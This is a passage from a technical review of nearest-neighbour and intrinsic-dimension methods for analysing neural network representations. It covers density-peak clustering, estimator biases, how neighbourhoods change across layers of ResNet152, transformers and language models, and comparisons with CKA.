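$$\hat\rho(x)=\frac{k}{n\,\omega_d\,r_k(x)^d}$$

The density estimate is very sensitive to *d*. If one input's *k*-th neighbour is 10% further away than another's, the first input's estimated density is lower by a factor of 1.2 when *d* = 2 and by a factor of 2.6 when *d* = 10. The last hidden layer of the 152-layer image classifier that Doimo studied has 2,048 coordinates, and using that number as *d* would give a factor of more than 10⁸⁴. Doimo therefore uses the estimated intrinsic dimension.

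### Finding density peaks

Groups of similar inputs form peaks in density. Doimo and colleagues located these peaks in image classifiers with a method from d'Errico, Facco and colleagues (2018), *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering*.

The method first estimates the density at every input. An input is a peak if it is denser than all its *k* neighbours and does not appear on the neighbour list of any denser input. The second condition is necessary because one input can be on another's neighbour list without the reverse being true.

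Every other input links to its nearest denser input. Following these links leads through increasingly dense inputs to a peak, and all inputs that reach the same peak form a group.

Next, the method finds the borders between groups. An input in group α is on the border with group β if one of its *k* neighbours belongs to β and no other member of α is closer to that neighbour. The densest input on the border is the saddle, like the highest pass between two hills.

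Chance variation creates small peaks even in evenly spread data, so the last step merges peaks that are not statistically distinct. Doimo and colleagues merge α into β if

$$\log\rho_\alpha-\log\rho_{\alpha\beta}<2Z\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k+1)}}$$

where $\rho_\alpha$ is the density at the peak, $\rho_{\alpha\beta}$ is the density at the saddle, and *Z* sets the required confidence. With *k* = 30 and *Z* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.72, so a peak survives only if it is at least 2.1 times as dense as its saddle. Merging continues until every remaining peak passes. In the original version of density-peak clustering, as Glielmo and colleagues explain, the user had to pick the peaks by looking for dense points far from any denser one.

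The procedure uses no class labels, so a density peak need not correspond to a class. In the raw pixels of ImageNet photographs, for example, the two main peaks roughly separated light pictures from dark ones.

An error in the estimated dimension *d* changes which peaks survive. With a fixed *k*, the left-hand side of the merging rule equals *d* times the logarithm of the ratio of the saddle's *k*-th neighbour distance to the peak's. If the true dimension is 50 and the estimate is 34, this value shrinks by about a third for every pair of peak and saddle, and some real peaks will merge.

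### Noise, curvature and scale

An estimate of dimension refers to a particular scale. Points on a slightly noisy sheet look two-dimensional at distances larger than the noise, but at smaller distances they scatter in every direction.

Facco and colleagues showed this with 50,000 points on a plane, to which they added slight noise in 20 further directions. In random subsets of about 1,000 points, the distance to the second neighbour was usually larger than the noise, and the TwoNN estimate was 2. In larger subsets, neighbours were closer and the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets and looking for a plateau. For 1,032 handwritten 2s from MNIST, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 in subsets of 300 to 500 images and was higher on the full set.

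Gride keeps all the data and uses more distant neighbours instead. Doimo compared the two approaches on a one-dimensional spiral with noise. TwoNN still favoured two dimensions when the average neighbour distance was about four times the size of the noise, whereas Gride already favoured one at about three times.

Using more distant neighbours does not always solve the problem. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) tested different pairs of neighbours on a set of shapes, including a helix, and got the best results overall with the first and second. They suggest that with 2,500 points on the helix, the eighth neighbour often lies on a different turn of the coil.

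Large neighbourhoods can also produce a wrong estimate with a narrow margin of error. On evenly spread two-dimensional data, Gride with *k* = 256 estimated the dimension as 1.930, with a 95% margin of 0.001. The margin covers random variation but not the error that arises when neighbourhoods reach the edge of the data.

Sometimes noise affects the estimate at every scale. Ong and colleagues compared 14 estimators on points near a six-dimensional sphere in 11-dimensional space. Without noise, every estimate was between 5.8 and 7. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, 12 of the 14 estimates were between 8 and 11. Ong and colleagues call the problem partly ill-defined, because noisy data do fill every available dimension.

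Dimension is also difficult to estimate for images. The Isomap faces are 698 pictures of an artificial face that differ in horizontal angle, vertical angle and lighting. TwoNN estimated their dimension as 3.5, and Levina and Bickel's estimator gave 4.3. Levina and Bickel consider about 4 reasonable because flat pictures of a solid face need more than one basic view. However, if the pictures change smoothly with only these three settings, they cannot have more than three dimensions, so 4.3 looks like an overestimate.

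### Too few points in high dimensions

Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes four times as many points in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as many in fifty. In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are therefore not very close, and the density may change considerably between a point and its second-nearest neighbour. The ratios of the second-neighbour distance to the first also become hard to distinguish from 1. Half of them should be below 1.41 in two dimensions, but below 1.014 in fifty.

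Estimates of dimension are usually too low when the true dimension is high. Doimo applied the Gride estimator to 32,000 points spread evenly through cubes of different dimensions. The estimates for two dimensions were 1.97 at the smallest scale and 1.98 at a larger one, while those for fifty dimensions were 34 and 30. He attributes the shortfall to the share of points near the boundary, which grows with dimension. Part of the ball around each of these points is empty.

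Levina and Bickel concluded that sample size contributed more to the underestimate than edge effects did, because removing points near the edge improved the estimates little. Ong and colleagues' results support this. With 2,500 points on spheres, which have no edge, TwoNN, Gride, and Levina and Bickel's estimator still gave values that were too low, and the error grew as the dimension rose from 10 to 40.

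In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) used TwoNN on protein and image models and estimated intrinsic dimensions as high as 32 in some layers. The true values may well be higher.

Ong and colleagues propose an estimator called L2N2 to correct the shortfall. It averages $-\log(\log\mu)$ over the inputs. In large samples, this average approaches $\log d$ plus a known constant, about 0.577, whatever the density. They prove this for smooth manifolds whose density is neither zero nor infinite anywhere. Taking the second logarithm reduces the influence of extreme values of $\mu$.

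On the four ratios used earlier, the large-sample version of L2N2 gives 2.7, while TwoNN gives 4.2. For samples of realistic size, Ong and colleagues calibrate the estimate using random Gaussian points (a bell curve in every direction) of known dimension. Levina and Bickel had rejected this kind of calibration because the bias depends on how the data are distributed.

The Gaussian adjustment worked well on spheres. On 24 test shapes with 2,500 points each, L2N2 had an average error of 10.0%, compared with 11.0% for TwoNN and 16.0% for Levina and Bickel's estimator. Neither result shows that the adjustment suits network representations. The adjustment also depends on a rough guess at the dimension being estimated. Ong and colleagues calibrated it with dimensions 1 to 20 for the test shapes and 10 to 40 for most of the real data.

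Their check on MNIST used autoencoders, networks that squeeze each image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. Reconstruction error was about 21% higher when the number of units in the middle layer matched the TwoNN estimate than when it matched the L2N2 estimate. Widening the layer beyond the L2N2 estimate did not reduce the error. This is only indirect evidence about dimension, because a curved surface can need more coordinates than it has dimensions. The surface of a ball, for example, is two-dimensional but takes three coordinates to describe without a break.

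### Uneven data and duplicates

All these estimators tolerate differences in density between distant regions. They are less reliable when density changes sharply within one neighbourhood, which is more likely with a large *k*.

Differences in dimension are harder to deal with. If half of the inputs lie on a curve and half on a ten-dimensional surface, a single estimate describes neither. Doimo discusses a method called Hidalgo, which uses the TwoNN ratios to sort inputs into groups of different dimension. The sorting is difficult because one ratio is compatible with many dimensions. For example, a ratio of 1.2 could easily occur in either two dimensions or ten.

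Duplicates violate the assumptions. If two inputs have identical representations, $r_1$ is zero and the ratio is undefined, and if they are almost identical, the ratio is very large. Adding one input with a ratio of 1,000 to the four in the example would lower the TwoNN estimate from 4.2 to 0.6. An input with *k* exact copies would have infinite estimated density, and the density-peak method would treat it as a peak.

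Language data are especially prone to this. Before the first layer, a text's last-token representation may depend only on which token comes last, so thousands of texts that end in a full stop can have the same representation. Removing exact duplicates first is essential. Discarding the largest ratios, as Facco and colleagues do, also protects against near-duplicates if they make up less than a tenth of the data.

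### Evidence against a single smooth manifold

Robinson and colleagues tested the manifold hypothesis on token vectors by looking for changes in the slope of log count against log radius. They also tested the weaker fibre bundle hypothesis, which allows the surface to have some thickness. A thick surface has more dimensions at small scales than at large ones, so the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. The second test is important because ordinary noise also makes the slope fall.

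| Model | Tokens | Tokens where the slope changed | Tokens where it rose (smaller radii) | Tokens where it rose (larger radii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

In each model, only about one token in a thousand failed the manifold test, and far fewer failed the weaker one. Even a few clear exceptions refute the claim that all tokens lie on one gently curved surface. But the test leaves open whether the surroundings of most tokens are smooth or irregular, because a token may have passed only because too few others were nearby for the test to detect a change.

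A slope change is evidence against a manifold only at radii smaller than the manifold's reach, which is small if the surface bends tightly or comes back close to itself. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If they set it too high, a tightly curved manifold could also explain the results, but that would do little to justify estimators that assume a point's surroundings are flat.

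The estimated dimension also varied greatly from token to token. In Mistral 7B, the middle half of the small-radius estimates ran from 9 to 220. Part of that spread must be estimation error, since dimensions this high are very hard to measure. For at least half of Llemma's tokens, the estimate was 4,096, which is the number of coordinates and far too high to establish from 32,016 points. The larger-radius estimates for Mistral were much more consistent, with the middle half between 5 and 9.

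### Which methods need the assumption

The table lists what each neighbour method assumes.

| Method | What it assumes about the data |
|---|---|
| Neighbour lists, neighbourhood overlap, label overlap, information imbalance | Only that the chosen distance is meaningful |
| Distance to the *k*-th neighbour | Only that the chosen distance is meaningful |
| TwoNN | One dimension and constant density as far as the second neighbour |
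| Levina and Bickel's estimator | One dimension and constant density as far as the *k*-th neighbour |
| Gride | One dimension and constant density as far as neighbour 2*k* |
| k-NN density and density peaks | Nearly constant density as far as the *k*-th neighbour, and the same known dimension everywhere |

All of these methods can be used on data that form several separate pieces instead of one connected surface, as long as each piece is smooth at the scale of a neighbourhood. Estimating density also requires the pieces to have the same dimension, because points per unit of length and points per unit of area are not comparable.

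If the dimension is the same everywhere, ranking inputs by k-NN density gives the reverse of ranking them by the distance to their *k*-th neighbour. A detector that only has to find the most isolated inputs can therefore use this distance without estimating dimension or density.

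## How neighbourhoods change through trained networks

Much of what researchers know about how neighbours change with depth comes from ResNet152, an image classifier from 2015. In 2020, Doimo and colleagues ran 90,000 ImageNet photographs through it, 300 from each of 300 classes, and compared each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours at different layers.

### A late and sudden change

Label overlap was still 0.10 at layer 142 but had reached 0.72 at layer 151. The overlap between each layer's neighbour lists and those at the output rose slightly later. It was near zero up to layer 142, 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152, the last before the output.

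At layer 151, where the average was 0.72, some images had neighbours almost entirely from their own class, while others still had almost none from it. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which a liquid begins to freeze at scattered points while the rest stays disordered.

The first layer replaced about 80% of each image's list of nearest neighbours. Adjacent layers then shared about 95% of neighbours until layer 142, where the overlap fell to 55% in a single step. Between these two changes, it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of the neighbours. It would have taken about 14 if each layer had permanently replaced a random 5%, so probably either some lost neighbours return or the same few places at the end of each list keep changing.

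In his 2022 thesis, Doimo found the same late rise in overlap across ten convolutional classifiers, and it tended to be more abrupt and closer to the output in deeper networks. Within the blocks of DenseNets, however, where each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier layers directly, the overlap rose and fell from layer to layer.

### Class information before the change

Doimo also trained a linear classifier on the output of each of several ResNet152 layers, using five sixths of the photographs, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost steadily with depth, so the sudden change in neighbours does not mean that most of the classification happens in the last ten layers. For the easier task of telling animals from objects, accuracy stopped improving around layer 124, well before neighbours began to share a class.

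There are two likely reasons why the linear classifier detects the classes earlier. Distances between neighbours depend on all the activations, whereas a linear classifier can use a few helpful directions and ignore the others. The linear classifier also received simpler data, because Doimo first averaged each filter's output over all positions in the image. Hryniowski and Wong found that averaging over small patches raised label overlap in a smaller classifier, so this step may explain part of the difference.

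Averaging alone can change neighbours greatly. Layer 151 of ResNet152 produces 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions, and layer 152 averages them over the positions. This step has no trained weights and cannot add information about the image, yet it raises the overlap with the output from 0.35 to 0.73. Doimo and colleagues report that the neighbour lists before and after the last large reshuffle overlap by 0.61, while Doimo's thesis gives 0.31 for what appears to be the same step. Either way, much of the change in neighbours near the output comes from discarding the positions of features.

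### From two groups to single classes

Two large density peaks appear at layer 97, one with more animals and the other with more objects. They still hold 97% of the images at layer 142, then break up, first into groups of related classes and later into single classes. At layer 145, for example, Doimo and colleagues found separate peaks for some breeds of dog, some arachnids and some four-wheeled vehicles.

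They measured how well the peaks match the labels with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two ways of grouping the same images. It counts the pairs of images that both groupings put together or both keep apart, and corrects the count for chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The ARI between the peaks and the division into animals and objects was only 0.22, so the early separation of animals from objects is only partial. If the two peaks were equal in size, this score would put about 73% of the images on the right side, compared with 50% by chance.

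Doimo's thesis gives figures for label overlap and the ARI with the 300 classes over the last layers.

| Layer | Label overlap | ARI between density peaks and classes |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Output | 0.83 | 0.6 |

Neighbours begin to share a class before the classes form separate density peaks. At layer 148, about half of an image's neighbours share its class, but the density between classes is often still too high for the method to separate them.

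The peaks at the output still partly reflect the earlier groups. When Doimo and colleagues joined the animal peaks in order of the density between them, the resulting tree first separated mammals from other animals and placed similar breeds of dog on neighbouring branches. The density-peak method uses no labels, but the network was trained with them. Related animals also look alike, so visual similarity alone could explain the tree.

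A similar order appeared during training. Doimo trained a ResNet152 for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and examined its output layer at different points. After one epoch, about 90% of an image's neighbours shared its broad category, animal or object. Label overlap for the 300 classes rose mostly during the first 13 epochs, while the ARI with those classes kept rising until the end of training.

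The number of peaks is a less reliable measure than what they contain. An untrained ResNet152 already has roughly 50 to 100 peaks at each layer Doimo examined. The count also depends on how density is estimated. In the raw pixels, a fixed *k* of 30 gave four peaks, but a method that chooses *k* separately for each image gave 49.

### Hubs in the middle layers

Around layer 34, a few images appear on very many neighbour lists. Doimo and colleagues found that the ten most frequent images appeared on almost half of the 90,000 lists, and the most frequent appeared on 75,663. That is about 2,500 times the average, which is exactly 30 because there are as many lists as images and each list has 30 places.

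At this depth, most points lie roughly on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, and a few lie near its centre. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius *R* are almost always close to a right angle apart as seen from the centre, so the distance between them is about 1.41*R*. A point at the centre is only *R* away from each of them, so it is closer to most points than they are to one another and appears on most of their nearest-neighbour lists.

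The hubs in ResNet152 were mostly very simple pictures, such as a dot or blob on a plain background. A photograph of a dog and one of a lorry can both have such a picture as a neighbour at layer 34, even if the network has detected nothing common to the two.

Hubs also make neighbourhood overlap harder to interpret. Suppose the same ten hubs each appear on half of the lists at two layers, with those lists chosen independently at each layer. On average, 2.5 of the 30 neighbours will then match, giving an overlap of 0.08 from hubs alone. With 90,000 images and no hubs, the overlap expected by chance is only 0.0003. A simple check is to compare each image's list at one layer with a different image's list at the other. Any overlap well above 0.0003 then comes from images that are on many lists.

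In this part of ResNet152, the 95% overlap between adjacent layers may partly reflect the same images remaining hubs from one layer to the next. Hubs less easily explain the late rise in label overlap, because an image that appears on neighbour lists from all 300 classes has the wrong label for nearly all of them.

### Easier images, smoother change

Doimo and colleagues also trained ResNet152 on simpler image datasets. On MNIST, label overlap was already 0.78 in the raw pixels and reached 1 by layer 34. They then shrank the digits and placed them at random positions in a larger picture, which lowered the raw-pixel overlap to about 0.17. On these altered digits and on CIFAR-10, label overlap rose gradually from around layer 34, whereas on ImageNet it did not start to rise until layer 142.

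They attribute the smoother change to the simpler class structure. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each, with little or no hierarchy. ImageNet's labels form a hierarchy, in which a dog breed falls under dogs, then mammals, then animals, and the network may need many layers to separate each level.

This explanation fits the order in which the density peaks appear, but the collections also differ in number of classes, number of images and amount of detail. Training the same network on ten unrelated ImageNet classes and on ten breeds of dog would separate the effect of the hierarchy from the effect of the number of classes.

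### A smooth version of label overlap

Label overlap changes only when a neighbour enters or leaves a list. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, use a measure that changes smoothly. Every other input counts, but its weight falls off with its distance. In the notation of *σ²R Loss* (2020), the measure for *m* inputs is

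$$L=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}$$

The fraction is the share of the total weight that belongs to an input's own class, so *L* is low when classes are well separated. Like *k*, the temperature *T* controls the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose an input has one neighbour of its own class at a squared distance of 1 and one of another class at a squared distance of 2. The first has 73% of the weight when *T* = 1 but only 52% when *T* = 10, because raising *T* reduces the effect of distance.

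The measure is smooth, so it can serve as a training objective as well as a description of a trained network. It is less convenient for comparing layers, because doubling every activation changes *L* unless *T* also increases fourfold, even though all neighbour lists stay the same. Doimo and colleagues cite the measure as an earlier way to track how neighbours change across layers and during training.

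### The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension changes across layers in a different way from label overlap. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. They estimated the dimension separately for each of seven categories, using 500 images per category. In most of the networks, the average estimate rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120 between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network.

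In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate a low dimension of about 18, but they needed about 200 straight directions to account for 90% of the variation. They conclude that the representations lie on a strongly curved surface rather than in a flat space with few directions.

Training causes the rise and fall in intrinsic dimension across layers. With random weights, VGG-16 had a flat TwoNN profile. When the network was trained to memorise images with shuffled labels, the dimension stayed high in the last hidden layer. A linear measure of dimension gave similar profiles before and after training, so it would have missed the effect of training.

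Ansuini and colleagues also compared the last hidden layers of the 14 networks, this time using about 2,000 training images from all categories. The estimated dimension ranged from about 12 for ResNet152 to 25 for AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the networks. The dimension had a positive correlation of 0.94 with the error rate on new images.

The correlation is strong, but these networks differ in depth, design and training as well as in dimension. Doimo looked for the same relationship within one network, using 895 ImageNet classes with 1,300 images each. At ResNet152's output, the dimensions of individual classes ranged from 13 to 29 and were almost unrelated to how accurately the network classified them. Dimension may help to rank classifiers of these families, but it does not show which classes a network is likely to get wrong.

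Dimension and neighbours can also change separately. On the altered MNIST digits, label overlap rose from about 0.17 while the estimated dimension stayed low and nearly constant.

### Whether the early rise is real

The usual explanation for the early rise in estimated dimension is that the network removes differences in brightness and contrast. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives an example of how this can raise the estimate. If one coordinate of a data set is multiplied by a very large number, the points lie nearly along a line, and an estimator returns a dimension of one. A network that shrinks this coordinate again lets the estimator detect the other directions, so the estimate rises although the true dimension has not changed.

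*Prune and distill* (2022) found a similar pattern in the visual cortex of rats, where the estimated dimension increased over the first three of four successive areas and fell in the last. This makes it less likely that the pattern occurs only in artificial networks, but it does not test the explanation based on brightness.

Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise in most networks. Their proof uses the fact that common layers are Lipschitz, meaning that each layer increases the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor *L*. All inputs within distance *r* of a point therefore end up within *Lr* of that point's new position, so the share of the data within *Lr* after the layer is at least as large as the share within *r* before it. If the share before the layer shrinks as $r^d$ when *r* approaches zero, the share after it cannot shrink faster, so the dimension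 after the layer is at most *d*.

They conclude that published profiles do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. Estimating the dimension of each class separately does not remove the conflict, because the single-class estimates in ResNet-34 also rise.

The proof shows that early layers cannot move the data onto a higher-dimensional surface, which is a common reading of the profiles. The profiles are still useful because an estimator works at the distances between images in a sample of a few thousand, whereas the true dimension is defined by letting the radius approach zero. A rise in the estimate can therefore show that variation has become more evenly spread over directions at that scale, as in the example of the stretched coordinate.

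Later work supports the shape of the profile more than its height. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (September 2026) reported the same rise and fall in AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets, using three estimators on subsamples of 500 images. It also warns that the early peak may be overestimated, because ratios of neighbour distances there are close to 1. Ansuini and colleagues, however, had treated estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, meaning the true values could be higher. A peak of 100 to 120 is therefore best read as high, but the number itself is not very reliable.

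### Transformers trained on images and proteins

Neighbours do not change late in every deep network. Doimo studied a Vision Transformer, a classifier that divides each image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Halfway through the network, about 40% of an image's neighbours shared its class. Label overlap then levelled off at around 0.58 for several layers and reached 0.75 at the output, compared with 0.83 in ResNet152.

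Doimo represented each image by the vector of a single token that gathers information for the final classification, but used a full grid of positions at most layers of ResNet152. This choice may explain some of the difference between the two networks.

In networks trained without labels, same-class neighbours are instead most common in the middle layers. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues studied the ESM-2 transformers, which predict missing amino acids in proteins, and the iGPT transformers, which predict the next pixel in a picture. They represented each protein or picture as a single point by averaging the vectors of all its tokens.

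In the ESM-2 models, the estimated dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch of layers and rose again near the output. Neighbours changed fastest around the early peak, where adjacent layers shared only about half of them. In the low stretch, adjacent layers of the larger models shared more than 90% of their neighbours.

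Valeriani and colleagues used 10,256 proteins from 288 superfamilies to see what the neighbours had in common. Proteins in a superfamily share an ancestor and have similar structures, but their sequences may be quite different. The researchers excluded close relatives, which would have been easy to match. The share of an input's ten neighbours from the same superfamily rose from almost zero to about 0.8 in the low stretch, then fell to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. Searching for related proteins with a middle layer instead of the last one improved the results by about 6%.

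The iGPT models were trained without class labels, yet about two fifths of the way through the largest model, 35% of an image's neighbours shared its ImageNet class. This is close to the 37% at the output of AlexNet, which was trained on the labels. The figure was 27% in the medium iGPT model and 15% in the smallest. At this depth in the two larger models, the estimated dimension also reached a minimum between two peaks.

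Valeriani and colleagues propose choosing the layer at such a minimum in dimension when labels are scarce. The rule worked on the protein and image models they tested, but low dimension alone does not identify a good layer. In the iGPT models, dimension also falls near the output, where hardly any neighbours share a class. The smallest iGPT model has no second peak, so the rule is less useful for it, although its label overlap is highest at about the same depth as in the other iGPT models.

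The researchers propose that the first part of each network compresses the input into an abstract description and the last part turns this back into pixels or amino acids. This would explain why same-class neighbours are lost near the output, which does not happen in classifiers. However, the evidence is a match between three curves (dimension, neighbour change and label overlap), and they did not test the explanation by changing the networks.

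### Language models

Results for language models are less complete. Valeriani and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, using sentences labelled by sentiment. The estimated dimension had three peaks separated by two minima. Neighbouring sentences most often shared a sentiment label at the first minimum, as the rule predicts. Valeriani and colleagues describe the later layers as more complex and still under study. In GPT-2-XL, an older and smaller model, they found no second peak.

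In 2026, Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using last-token vectors. They averaged Gride estimates at six scales, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. The three profiles were fairly similar, and all rose in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer say that other researchers often interpret such profiles as the emergence of abstractions or as phase transitions.

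Their proof needs a small change for language models. The last token's vector at one layer depends on the vectors of all earlier tokens at the layer below, not only on its own previous vector, so the theorem does not directly rule out a rise in dimension. But there are only finitely many texts of a given length, so their vectors form a finite set, which has a true dimension of zero at every layer. Any positive estimate therefore describes how the vectors are spread at some scale. An early rise in the estimate may simply mean that the last token's vector has begun to reflect the words before it.

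Gardinazzi and colleagues found that most holes in neighbour graphs persisted through a long stretch of layers after the early ones, which partly parallels the results for protein models. They also checked a neighbour measurement by removing layers, and few other researchers have tested such measurements by intervening in the network.

### Whether the network uses the arrangement

Rescaling a layer's coordinates can change an input's nearest neighbour without changing the network's outputs. Suppose that three inputs have representations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) at some layer. The nearest neighbour of the first is the second. Tripling the first coordinate moves the second input to (3, 0), so the third becomes the nearest. The next layer can compensate by dividing its weights for that coordinate by three, which leaves every later activation the same as before.

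Training may favour arrangements in which neighbours matter, but only an experiment can show whether they do. A related study, *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), measured dimension in models that process both images and text. It counted how many directions account for 70% of the variation at each layer, a measure that does not use neighbours. The dimension of the image tokens stayed low until the middle-to-late layers in a model that attaches a separately trained image encoder to a language model, but began to rise much earlier in a model that learns to process images and text together.

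To test whether the layers they had identified matter, researchers added random noise to the activations of either early or late layers and measured accuracy on questions about images. In one model, LLaVA-Vicuna, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.1% with noise in the early layers and to 46.7% with noise in the late ones. The comparison is uneven because the early range covers 8 layers and the late range 17. Noise also disturbs everything a layer represents, so the drop shows that the model depends on these layers, but not that it depends on how they arrange the inputs.

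## Why neighbour scores resist some distortions that affect global scores

Neighbourhood overlap depends only on which inputs are closest together, whereas global similarity scores, the most widely used being centred kernel alignment (CKA), depend on every pair of inputs. There are four main reasons to think that neighbour scores are more robust than CKA, but none holds in every case.

### CKA and related scores

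Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. The usual version, linear CKA, takes three steps.

1. In each representation, subtract the average vector from every input's vector, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
2. For every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, compute the inner product of their vectors, which is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. This gives a table $K_{ij}$ for one representation and $L_{ij}$ for the other.
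3. Compare the two tables entry by entry:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the tables are proportional. Rotating a representation, or multiplying all its activations by the same number, changes neither CKA nor any neighbour list. If each representation has only one coordinate, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two coordinates. Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with another similarity measure, called a kernel.

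Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two representations by finding weighted sums of coordinates in one that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other, then averaging the correlations. The result stays the same under any invertible linear change to either representation, such as stretching some coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues showed that no score with this property can measure meaningful similarity when a representation has more coordinates than there are inputs. A linear change can then turn almost any arrangement of the points into any other.

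Procrustes scores rotate or reflect one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible, then measure the distance that remains.

### Changes that leave neighbour lists intact

Suppose that at one layer, eight inputs lie on a line in four close pairs, at 0 and 1, 10 and 11, 20 and 21, and 30 and 31. At another layer, the same pairs, in the same order, lie at 10 and 11, 30 and 31, 0 and 1, and 20 and 21. Every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so neighbourhood overlap with *k* = 1 is 1, but linear CKA is almost exactly 0.

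CKA correctly gives a low score here, because the pairs have moved relative to one another. The score is a distortion only if the analyst does not care about the positions of the pairs.

CKA can fall even when the order of all distances stays the same. Give every input an extra coordinate of its own, equal to *a* for that input and 0 for all the others. Every squared distance grows by 2*a*², so all neighbour lists remain identical for any *k*. As *a* grows, however, the linear CKA between the original and altered points falls towards $\sqrt{D/(n-1)}$. Here *D* is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions share the variance:

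$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the *i*-th principal direction of the original points. Ten directions with equal variance give *D* = 10, while a single dominant direction gives a value near 1. With 10,000 inputs and *D* = 10, CKA falls towards 0.03. No real network adds a coordinate for each input, but many coordinates of independent noise have a similar effect, because they add nearly the same amount to every squared distance.

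Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed a more realistic change. They take a set of representations, leave a subset *S* in place and move all the other points the same distance in one direction. As that distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and altered sets approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\text{mean of }S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

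where *ρ* is the share of points in *S*, here at most one half. Suppose half of the points move, the difference between the two halves originally accounts for 5% of the variance, and *D* = 10. CKA then falls towards 0.16. If the halves were already separate groups and move apart, neighbour lists change only for inputs that had neighbours in both.

Such a move may make no difference to the network. Davari and colleagues point out that the next layer's output doesn't change if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement. They also prove that if a flat boundary separates the two subsets, the points can move in a direction that preserves the boundary and the gap on either side of it. The same linear classifier would then work equally well on both versions, despite the low CKA. In experiments, they used optimisation to raise or lower CKA without substantially changing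 what the networks did. An optimiser could presumably target neighbourhood overlap too.

The size of the drop depends on the data. In the first section's example of six inputs on a line, the distances between two groups grew roughly tenfold, but linear CKA between the two versions is still 0.98 because the gap between the groups already accounted for nearly all the variance.

Neighbour lists can also change when the network's output does not, such as when a coordinate is rescaled and the next layer's weights cancel the rescaling. A score that ignored every such change would have the same problem as CCA.

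### A few extreme inputs

Linear CKA sums products over all pairs of inputs, so inputs with very large activations can dominate it. Davari and colleagues' formula also covers moving a single input. With 10,000 inputs, *D* = 10 and a moved input that starts at a typical distance from the centre, CKA approaches 0.0003 as that input moves away, even though the other 9,999 stay in place.

Moving one input hardly changes neighbourhood overlap. If *k* = 10 and the input was on ten other neighbour lists, each of those lists loses one member and the input's own list may change completely, but the overlap is still at least 0.9998. In the worst case, the move changes one place on every other list, which lowers the overlap by only slightly more than 1/*k*.

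The formula describes what happens at extreme distances. By a rough calculation, the input in this example would have to be more than 50 times as far from the centre as a typical input before CKA fell to 0.7, so an ordinary outlier would have little effect on CKA.

Inputs this extreme occur in some networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied image classifiers that were very wide or deep for the amount of training data. In these networks, CKA was high between all the layers in a long consecutive run, which suggested that each layer changed the representation little. The cause was a small group of images whose activations along one direction were orders of magnitude above the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from a different random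 start.

Nguyen and colleagues then left out the 10% of images with the largest values and recomputed CKA. The run of similar layers disappeared in all three networks they tested this way, and in one of them, leaving out 1% was enough.

When a single direction accounts for almost all the variance in each of two representations, linear CKA depends almost entirely on whether the images have matching positions along those two directions. If the same images dominate two layers, CKA is high however the other images are arranged. If different images dominate two networks, CKA can be low even when the other images are arranged alike. Extreme inputs can therefore make CKA too high or too low. Nguyen and colleagues found the problem with every kernel they tried, though it was strongest with the linear one.

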